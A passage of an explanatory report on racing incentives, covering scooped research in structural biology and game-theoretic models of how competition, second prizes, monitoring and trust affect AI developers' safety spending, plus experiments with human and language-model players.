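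Winning teams were a little more likely to come from top universities, but the order of finish was hard to predict and the two structures were nearly equal in quality. Differences in how the papers fared therefore mostly reflect which came first. Losing a race reduced the chance of publication from 88 percent to about 85, and the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal from 32 percent to 26. The losing paper also received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. It still received about 44 percent of the pair's total, so Hill and Stein call the division of credit "far from" winner-take-all.

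Losses varied widely around this average. Hill and Stein (2023), in a working paper also called *Scooped!*, found that papers less than a month behind lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. Reputation also mattered, since a little-known team that beat a prominent one received only 46 percent of the citations. Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and those early in their careers received 34 percent fewer.

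Some teams learned that they had been beaten after collecting their data but before uploading a structure, so they could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer from data collection to upload than teams that had already uploaded when they lost. They also tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's structure to help build their own. Of the teams in these races, they come closest to a follower that waits and releases something better. They still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners, but nobody knows how they would have done if they had hurried, and the comparison leaves out teams that gave up before uploading anything.

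### Scientists expect a smaller second prize

Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, and most of the answers were far too pessimistic. On average, the scientists put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the archive's records suggest 3 percent. They thought a beaten project had a 67 percent chance of publication, but the true figure was 85 percent. They also expected a beaten project to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the measured loss was 21 percent.

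The survey described an especially promising project, which is more likely to have rivals. Scientists may also count kinds of overlap that the archive doesn't show. In the working paper, the closest matching projects had an 8 percent chance of being beaten, still far below 27 percent.

Such beliefs matter because scientists decide when to stop on the basis of what they expect. The stopping condition shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a rival is certain to be in the race and started within six months of the scientist, before or after. With the discount rate and speed of improvement from the earlier example of a lone firm, the results are:

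| Situation | Time spent | Quality reached (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 14 months | 91 |
| Second prize is 79% of the first (as measured in citations) | 10 months | 82 |
| Second prize is 41% of the first (as scientists expect) | 6 months | 66 |
| Winner takes all | 4 months | 48 |

In this example, scientists who expect the smaller second prize give up nearly three times as much quality as they would if they knew the real prize. The improvement curve is only an illustration, and citations are just part of a scientist's reward. Still, better information about the second prize could reduce rushing even if the prize stayed the same.

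Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have tried to increase the reward for publishing second by promising not to penalize a paper because a rival published similar findings shortly before. Structural biologists once had a simpler remedy. When someone had crystallized a protein, others usually left it alone. That custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

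### How far this applies to AI developers

Before anyone has released a model, an AI developer is in much the same position as these scientists. More work would improve its model, it doesn't know exactly how far along its rivals are, and it expects to lose something by being second. The protein data are good evidence that people in this position stop early and do worse work, as the theory of preemption predicts. The data also suggest that the most valuable products may be the most rushed, because they attract the most rivals. A developer that underestimates what it would still gain by coming second will hurry more than is in its own interest.

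The data are much less informative about what a developer should do after a rival has released a model. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper mostly confirms the first and has little room to improve on it, whereas a second AI model can be more reliable than the first or better at different tasks.

Scientific papers also don't compete on price, so two nearly identical ones can both collect citations. Developers selling nearly identical AI models push each other's prices down towards cost. The 44 percent share therefore can't be used to estimate what a second developer would earn. A developer with a copy of the first model might earn much less than that, while one with a clearly better model might earn more than the first developer.

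Finally, AI developers can replace a model within months, while a poor protein structure may remain the best available for years. Releasing early and fixing faults later is therefore less harmful for AI developers, at least when a new version can correct them. A better version can't undo the damage if the earlier one has already helped someone break into a hospital's computers.

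## Race models in which only the first developer wins

Much of the theory of research races assumes that whoever finishes second gets nothing. This assumption comes from the economics of patents, and many predictions that AI developers will neglect safety rest on it or something close to it. In structural biology, however, a researcher who finishes second still gets most of the credit that the winner gets.

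### From patents to AI

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined identical firms trying to make the same discovery. Each firm pays a sum x at the start, which buys it a rate of progress h(x), roughly its chance of finishing in any one year. The first to finish receives a prize worth V, and the others lose what they spent. If a is the combined rate of all its rivals and r is the discount rate, a firm expects to earn

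V · h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win and spends less. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because more firms are looking for it. Each firm also spends more than the firms would choose if they decided together, because part of its spending goes toward taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) keeps the winner-take-all prize but changes the costs, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. An extra rival then makes each firm spend more, because the race will probably end soon and a slow, cheap effort has little chance of winning. So even in a winner-take-all race, the effect of competition on each firm's effort depends on how firms pay for research.

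It is reasonable to assume a single winner when the first inventor gets a patent, because a patent lets the inventor stop others from using the invention. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the first inventor has exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when others may use the invention too. Gilbert also notes that patents give little protection in many industries. AI models resemble inventions that others may use, since rivals develop similar methods and sell comparable models soon afterwards.

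### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had a different reason to expect a large first prize. The first true AI might be powerful enough to transform the world, so each team would want to build it before the others and might skimp on precautions. Their model has five ingredients:

- Capability, c, measures how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and µ.
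- Safety, s, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.
- The number of teams is n.
- Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

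If nobody's capability is known, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s · e more to it than a rival's win. But the team might have won anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ / (e · n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. At that level of safety the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them would gain by changing its choice alone. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

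| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. A larger µ also lowers it, because cutting corners then does less to make up for a lack of ability. More teams usually raise the risk, except when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

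Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams in their model are safer when they know nothing about capabilities. When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none if the lead is tiny. Teams without this information can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut precautions in response.

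Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced this result to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They added luck to the model, so that a small lead only makes victory more likely. Races then become safer in most cases, since cutting corners improves a team's chances less. Unless a small lead still nearly guarantees victory, races are also safer when teams know each other's capabilities, because many teams learn that they are far apart and compete less hard.

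The model is winner-take-all only when enmity, e, is 1, although it is often cited as a winner-take-all race without that condition. At lower values of e, there is a second prize equal to 1 − e. A low e can reflect a lack of hostility, but it can also mean that a team accepts a rival's success because it would still do well itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, mentions a weak first-mover advantage as one reason a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. If two teams know nothing about capability and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when the loser gets nothing and zero when it gets half of what the winner gets.

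### A fixed budget for speed and safety

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions slow a team down, but the team has no budget to divide. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first, but has less left to prevent a catastrophe.

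If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm has more rivals to beat, so it moves a larger part of its budget from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The discovery also comes sooner with more firms in Loury's model, but there the firms achieve this by spending more money in total, whereas here all of the extra speed comes from spending less on safety.

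As the number of firms grows, AGI becomes worth less to the firm that builds it, because the chance of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, its expected value is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe as much as one that races, so it may as well race and hope to win. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. The same reasoning gives such a company a selfish reason to support regulation, if the rules bind its rivals too.

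The same critical number determines whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. AGI always arrives sooner, but if there are few firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. If there are many, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when only a few firms are racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

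### Close races and desperate laggards

In the models so far, each firm chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two rivals decide again in each period, as their knowledge grows. The rivals represent states competing over military uses of AI, but AI developers face a similar choice. Each rival can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both rivals. A rival that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is between 0 and 1.

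Stafford and colleagues found that whether a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind depends on how bad it is to lose and on how well the less advanced technology works. If losing is tolerable, or the trailing developer has little chance of winning, it waits until it has caught up. The risk then rises as the gap closes because both developers deploy, though cautiously. If losing is nearly as bad as a disaster and the trailing developer has a real chance, it gambles on a technology that it doesn't yet understand. Catching up makes it more careful because it can get the same performance more safely.

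A large payoff for finishing second makes the trailing firm more likely to wait. A struggling company that can't survive another lost round is therefore a more worrying rival than one that would keep most of its customers after losing, even if both are equally far behind.

Making the technology safer can also increase the total risk of disaster, because rivals may then use its most powerful version sooner. In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one of two rivals starts ahead. If each attempt with the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither rival uses it until one of them has mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use it immediately. Safety research that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Each further improvement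 reduces the total risk only when the rivals would deploy the powerful version anyway.

### Giving the second firm a prize

The following example, made for this report, isolates the effect of the prize for finishing second. Two equal firms each put a share s of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of being first is its speed divided by the total speed. The winner's technology is safe with probability 1 − s. If it is safe, the winner receives V1 and the other firm V2. If it isn't, both get nothing.

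Suppose that one firm moves a further small amount ε into speed. Its chance of being first rises by ε/(4s). Being first rather than second is worth V1 − V2, provided that the technology is safe, so the firm gains (1 − s) · (V1 − V2) · ε/(4s). But half the time it would have been first anyway, and its technology is now more likely to fail, which costs it V1 · ε/2. The two are equal when

s = (V1 − V2) / (3V1 − V2)

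The chance of disaster is s, the probability that the winner's technology fails. It is 33 percent when the second prize, V2, is zero, 20 percent when V2 is half of the first prize, V1, and 9 percent when V2 is 80 percent of V1. The two firms have the same resources, technology and first prize in all three cases.

With more than two firms, it matters how the followers divide what is left. The same reasoning gives these chances of disaster:

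| Second prize (share of first) | Two firms | Five firms, each follower gets the full second prize | Five firms, followers split one second prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 20% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 9% | 14% | 39% |

A second prize makes developers race much less hard when each follower can expect to receive it. When four followers have to split it, each gets so little that developers race almost as hard as if the winner took everything. An AI market in which the first mover keeps half of the revenue could therefore be fairly safe with one follower but quite dangerous with four.

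The second prize could come from an agreement instead of the market. If the winner had to pay the loser a fifth of the prize, the two-firm risk would fall from 33 to 27 percent. If that fifth went to charity instead, and the firms cared only about their own money, the risk would stay at 33 percent because the loser would still get nothing.

The example assumes that only the first firm's technology can cause a disaster, but a firm that receives a second prize has usually released something too, and that may also be dangerous. Emery and colleagues found that races become more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the losers, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions. If a failure by either firm destroys both prizes, the total risk is 10 percent when V2 is 80 percent of V1, 27 percent when it is half of V1, and 44 percent when it is only 20 percent. The last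 figure is higher than the risk in a winner-take-all race in which the loser gives up and releases nothing. A small second prize can therefore increase the risk by keeping a second firm in the market without making either firm careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion about larger second prizes with a much more detailed model. In the model, three AI developers divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on stronger models. Faster research brings forward the date when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, but leaves less time to learn how to control it. One developer wins a contested prize, and each keeps a separate stake as long as there is no catastrophe.

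Gan starts by assuming that the contested prize makes up half of the total value, that the developers put half of their computing power into research, and that the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the contested prize falls to a quarter of the total, the share of computing power going to research drops to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe drops to 49 percent.

Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, Gan's developers would move faster than they would if they chose their speeds together, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent instead of 6. Each developer gains from finishing its own work sooner, while the danger it adds falls on all three. A second prize doesn't correct that, and it doesn't make the firms count harm to outsiders, which neither Gan's model nor the two-firm example includes.

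### Which conclusions survive

Some results of the winner-take-all models hold with any second prize smaller than the first, while others need the second prize to be small.

- Competition still reduces safety. In the two-firm example, both firms would be better off if both put less into speed, unless the two prizes are equal. The firms choose only once, though, and firms that watch each other and can stop may do better.
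- Additional competitors still raise the risk in the example, by an amount that depends on how the followers share what is left.
- Firms in a patent race still usually spend too much. Suppose that there are two firms in Loury's model, that the loser receives V2 when the winner finishes, that a rival working alone would take a year on average and that the discount rate is 10 percent. Each firm then spends more than the two would choose together unless V2 is over 91 percent of V1.
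- Rivals that are behind still gamble if losing is costly enough. The model of Stafford and colleagues already includes a second prize, since losing is never as bad as a disaster.
- The finding that information makes a race more dangerous depends less on the second prize than on whether a tiny lead is decisive.
- The race for a prize of negative value is much more fragile. Suppose that a disaster costs every firm half of V1, whether or not it took part. If the winner takes all, the race is worth something to each firm when there are three of them and nothing when there are four. With five, each expects to lose about 4 percent of V1. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 17 percent, since the other four would carry on, so it stays in. But if each follower receives more than a quarter of V1, the race has a positive value for every firm, however many there are. A worse disaster raises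 the necessary share, though never above one half.

A second prize can also lead too few firms to release early, a problem that winner-take-all models leave out. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the second firm to release gets a smaller share of the market but first sees whether its rival's technology is safe. If private tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and fewer firms then release early than would be best for the two together. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from a race to the bottom, to too few early releases, and then to no early releases, which is the right outcome at that level of risk.

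### If the prize is a decisive lead

People who expect a winner-take-all race can reasonably accept that the second company to release a current model can still earn a lot, which can be measured from revenue after a rival's release. They are worried about a later contest for much stronger AI, whose winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that nobody could challenge it afterwards. Customers can switch to another company's model next month, but a company or government that had used its AI to gain lasting military or economic control could deny its rivals another chance to compete.

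*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which only the first developer wins. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. Under these conditions, making the shared catastrophe more severe, even to the point of extinction, doesn't deter them. Well-designed liability could still deter them if it applied before deployment, because firms are uncertain how bad the outcome might be.

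Leads in software have often been brief. One reason a lead in AI might last longer is that AI helps to build better AI. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer with better internal models can make faster progress on the next version, and so pull further ahead.

In Gan's scenario, a short delay could matter a great deal. The period of rapid progress lasts 18 months at full speed, but progress accelerates so sharply that developers are only halfway after about 15 months. A developer three months behind would therefore still be at the halfway point when the first one had AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. By comparison, a three-month delay in releasing one of today's products might lose a developer some sales.

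The follower would still finish three months later if nothing stopped it. The second prize would be zero only if the winner used those three months to block its rivals, or at least to gain something they could never take back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning would allow such complete domination. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to secure a lead may only make its opponent speed up too. But rivals act on the advantage they expect. The research organization RAND modelled national races by comparing the perceived benefits of being first with the perceived risks, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

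A developer can't know in advance whether finishing first will bring a decisive lead, and even a fairly small chance that it will may change the developer's behaviour. Suppose the first prize is ordinarily worth 1 and the second 0.8, which gives a 9 percent chance of disaster in the two-firm example. Now add a 10 percent chance that the winner gains a decisive lead worth 10 and the loser gets nothing. The expected first prize becomes 1.9 and the second 0.72, and the chance of disaster rises to 24 percent. Both firms then take most of the risk they would take in a winner-take-all race, even though in nine cases out of ten the follower would do nearly as well as the winner.

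The two contests are also hard to separate in practice, because revenue from current models pays for the computing power and researchers that a developer needs to build stronger ones. A company might rush out an ordinary product because it fears running short of money for the later contest, even if coming second with that product would be profitable. But a follower that earns more by waiting could use the extra income to stay in the later contest, so an early release doesn't necessarily improve a developer's chances there.

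## Games with a shared disaster: slowing down when a rival is watching

A firm that drops out of a patent race gives up the prize and gets nothing in return. If the race could end in a disaster that destroys every firm's business, stopping has a benefit when the rival stops too. The rival has some reason to stop, because a disaster would also ruin it and it no longer has to fear being overtaken. Most of the race models in the previous section leave out this response, since their firms choose once and can't react to one another.

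### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose technology improves at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't restart. Each firm earns profits throughout, which rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Pushing the more advanced technology further risks a disaster, at a rate λ that may grow as the technology advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

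Let G be the yearly rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it carried on while its rival stood still. Over a short time dt, carrying on raises all of its later profits by a fraction G · dt and destroys them with probability λ · dt. A firm whose rival has stopped should therefore continue as long as

G > λ

This resembles the rule for when a lone firm should release its product, except that the hazard replaces the discount rate. The discount rate does not appear because this firm earns money whether it continues or not.

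When each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race always goes at least as far as a firm would push if its rival had never made any progress. It never goes beyond the point where two firms with equal progress would each want to stop if they believed the other was about to. A firm that stops there needs no contract, because it knows that its rival will notice and, having nothing to gain by going on alone, will stop too.

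The upper limit can still be a dangerous place. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year at a constant market share, and by a further 50 percent through the share it takes from a level rival. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. Their formulas then give these results:

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster on the way |
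|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms if they decide together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit when they compete | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit when they compete | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms that decide together ignore the extra 50 percent, because they can't both take share from each other. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for competing firms, both stop at the upper limit. So even firms that watch each other perfectly and trust each other to act sensibly can accept more than three times the risk that would suit them both.

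### Slow news and distrust

If a rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues because the rival is still pushing ahead. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and both firms may race until disaster strikes, though they may also both stop. With instant detection, racing until disaster would be impossible.

To find out how long is too long, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example with a constant hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. An endless race is possible only if the average delay exceeds

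(λ − α + β) / (r · α)

With their figures of α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1 a year, the limit is fifteen years. Rivals would surely learn of a halt at an AI developer sooner than that. But if r were 3 a year, as in a market where products become obsolete within months, the limit would be six months.

If detection is faster than this, every race ends, though not necessarily at once. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, so both may hold out for a while. With fast enough detection, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay, because a firm that holds out gains only what it earns before its rival notices.

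Distrust does more damage. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years and the other figures unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

- If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to ruin.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, two willing firms may both stop immediately or may both race for ever.
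- Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes attractive, and an endless race between willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent trust its probability is at most 4 percent.

These requirements are low, but they come from an example in which racing firms can expect a disaster within about a year. The requirement rises as the hazard falls. At a hazard of 60 percent a year, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster unless each firm sees at least a 38 percent chance that its rival is willing to slow down.

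A modest improvement in monitoring can also make matters worse, even where a large one would help, at least between firms that barely trust each other. When two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, each can carry on until it sees that the other has stopped. If news is slow, waiting for it adds a lot of danger, so both keep to the date. Faster news reduces that danger and makes waiting more tempting. At 8 percent trust in the original example, shortening the average delay from three years to one eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop. A firm does better by stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only if the delay falls below about seven months.

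The rule G > λ also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If an AI model remains dangerous for as long as it exists, a firm that stops still faces the risk it has already created. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm should then compare G with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is growing. A high but steady hazard no longer gives it any reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose their profits anyway have less to protect. In the example with the table, λ′/(r + λ) never exceeds 0.4, while level firms gain 0.8 from carrying on, so the upper limit disappears.

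### Slowing down and speeding up again

AI developers can slow down without stopping for good, and safety research continues in the meantime. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second paper (2026), models firms that can each choose any speed from zero to full speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction s of full speed. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, both risk a common disaster until the threshold catches up.

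Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In the first, both firms race at full speed for ever. In the second, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, the other hurries to catch up while the leader chooses whether to wait.

The outcome depends on the hazard above the threshold. (If the hazard varies with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.)

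- Below (1 − s)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies keeps level firms pacing for ever.
- Between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − s)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The lower boundary is based on the firms' total earnings. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − s)(α − β), so both prefer to race when the hazard is smaller than that. The upper boundary is (1 − s)α, the growth that a firm slightly ahead gives up by slowing alone to the speed of safety. If the hazard is larger than that, the firm gains by slowing for a while, even when it knows that its rival will never slow down.

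One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half of full speed. With time counted in years, the boundaries are 50 and 100 percent a year. A hazard just under 50 percent means a 39 percent chance of disaster in the first year, yet both firms would rather accept it than slow down. They ignore harm to others, so a hazard that is low for the firms may be intolerable for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of that harm into account.

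Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing but can remain stuck in a race. In one example from this range, a firm with a small lead earns 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing if its rival never slows down. This small loss is enough to keep the race going. If the rival would slow down too, the firm earns more by pacing than by racing.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If the threshold rises at 90 percent of full speed, the boundaries fall to 10 and 20 percent a year. But if the danger grows gradually as firms get further ahead of the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how closely safety research keeps up.

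A higher hazard also favours pacing, whereas it prolonged the race between firms that faced a permanent danger. Here a pause gives safety time to catch up, so a firm can benefit later from waiting. But if safety is far enough behind, the wait is too long to be worthwhile, and the firms race even under the pacing strategy.

Pacing also requires each firm to know how far the other has got, and developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, a capability stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment, when it starts to earn money and create risk. A firm can therefore race in secret for that long, and by the time its rival responds it has a lead that the rival can't close. Using the figures above, a discount rate of 300 percent a year and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh's second paper give the longest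 delay at which pacing still works:

| Hazard above the threshold (per year) | Longest delay before deployment |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 60% | 1 month |
| 75% | 3 months |
| 90% | 7 months |
| 100% or more | Pacing works at any delay |

Three more months of private work would be too long in the second of these rows and just short enough in the third. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators from an outside organization such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Rivals would then learn of a developer's progress sooner, without an earlier release. This also avoids using release dates to measure restraint, which is difficult because a developer that holds a model back may be improving its safety or using the model to get further ahead.

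### How large the incentive to race might be

Unlike these two papers, Gan's model of three developers tries to put realistic numbers on the race. If the developers race, they get through the period of rapid progress in 18 months. They would take 69 months if a common rule made all three devote the same share of computing power to research, with that share chosen for their joint profit.

Gan measures each developer's impatience by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before the developer accepted it. Under a common rule, the answer is a cut of 0.25 percentage points. For a racing developer it is 8.3 points, or 33 times as much, made up of three parts:

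- 0.25 points because later profits are worth less, which applies under the common rule too
- 0.50 points because a developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the contested prize

The last figure is assumed rather than measured. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their computing power into research. At that strength, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation shows that discounting and the neglected danger can't explain such fast racing by themselves, so if developers do race that fast, something like the contest must be driving them.

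The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on whether the contest or the neglected danger is removed first. The two causes multiply each other, so neither order gives the one right percentage. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each developer first takes account of all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the average is 44 percent, so the neglected danger then matters more than the contest.

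A developer that slows down alone achieves little in this model. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds all three. Harder racing also offsets part of the benefit of extra safety work. When every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 percent.

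These results seem more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's, but the models differ mainly in what the firms can do. Gan's developers fix their research shares for the whole period, so they can't slow down on condition that the others follow, or speed up again if the others don't. Pacing depends on those responses.

### People in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people would respond in this way. They recruited volunteers online, 338 of whom entered the main analysis. Each volunteer played a company in a two-player race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of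 being the last.

Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small beside the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever had gone furthest by the end. Players who tied shared it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

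If a race lasts the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the lowest-risk group, and still chose it 56 percent of the time in each of the other two.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that those who liked gambling would choose Unsafe at a different rate from those who didn't. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe.

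The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That would raise the probability of choosing Unsafe from 58 percent, the average in the experiment, to 65 percent. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

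The effect of being behind is hard to measure, partly because players fall behind by choosing Safe. Cautious people are therefore overrepresented among those who are losing, which can hide a tendency to take risks when behind. A better test would assign some players a handicap at random. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but only suggestive evidence that they gamble because they are behind.

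### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models, several of them small, inexpensive versions. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent.

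Even where averages were similar, people varied a great deal in how they played, while each model mostly repeated a few patterns. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fitted two of the patterns, both of which began with a Safe round, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fitted three.

The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, as was the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when ahead and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe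 more often when ahead (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

A model can also make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. The researchers did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' moves may reflect the wording of the instructions more than any strategy, and they are a poor guide to how the companies that made the models would behave.

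### Why a player who is behind can't gain by waiting

If people who are behind do take more risks, this need not contradict the two-firm model of quality, in which the second firm can gain by taking longer. The experiment removes everything that makes waiting profitable. A Safe round moves a player forward more slowly and doesn't produce a better product, and no customer can choose the more reliable company. The prize goes to whoever has progressed furthest, however small the lead, so a single Unsafe choice wins all 100 points against a rival who always chooses Safe.

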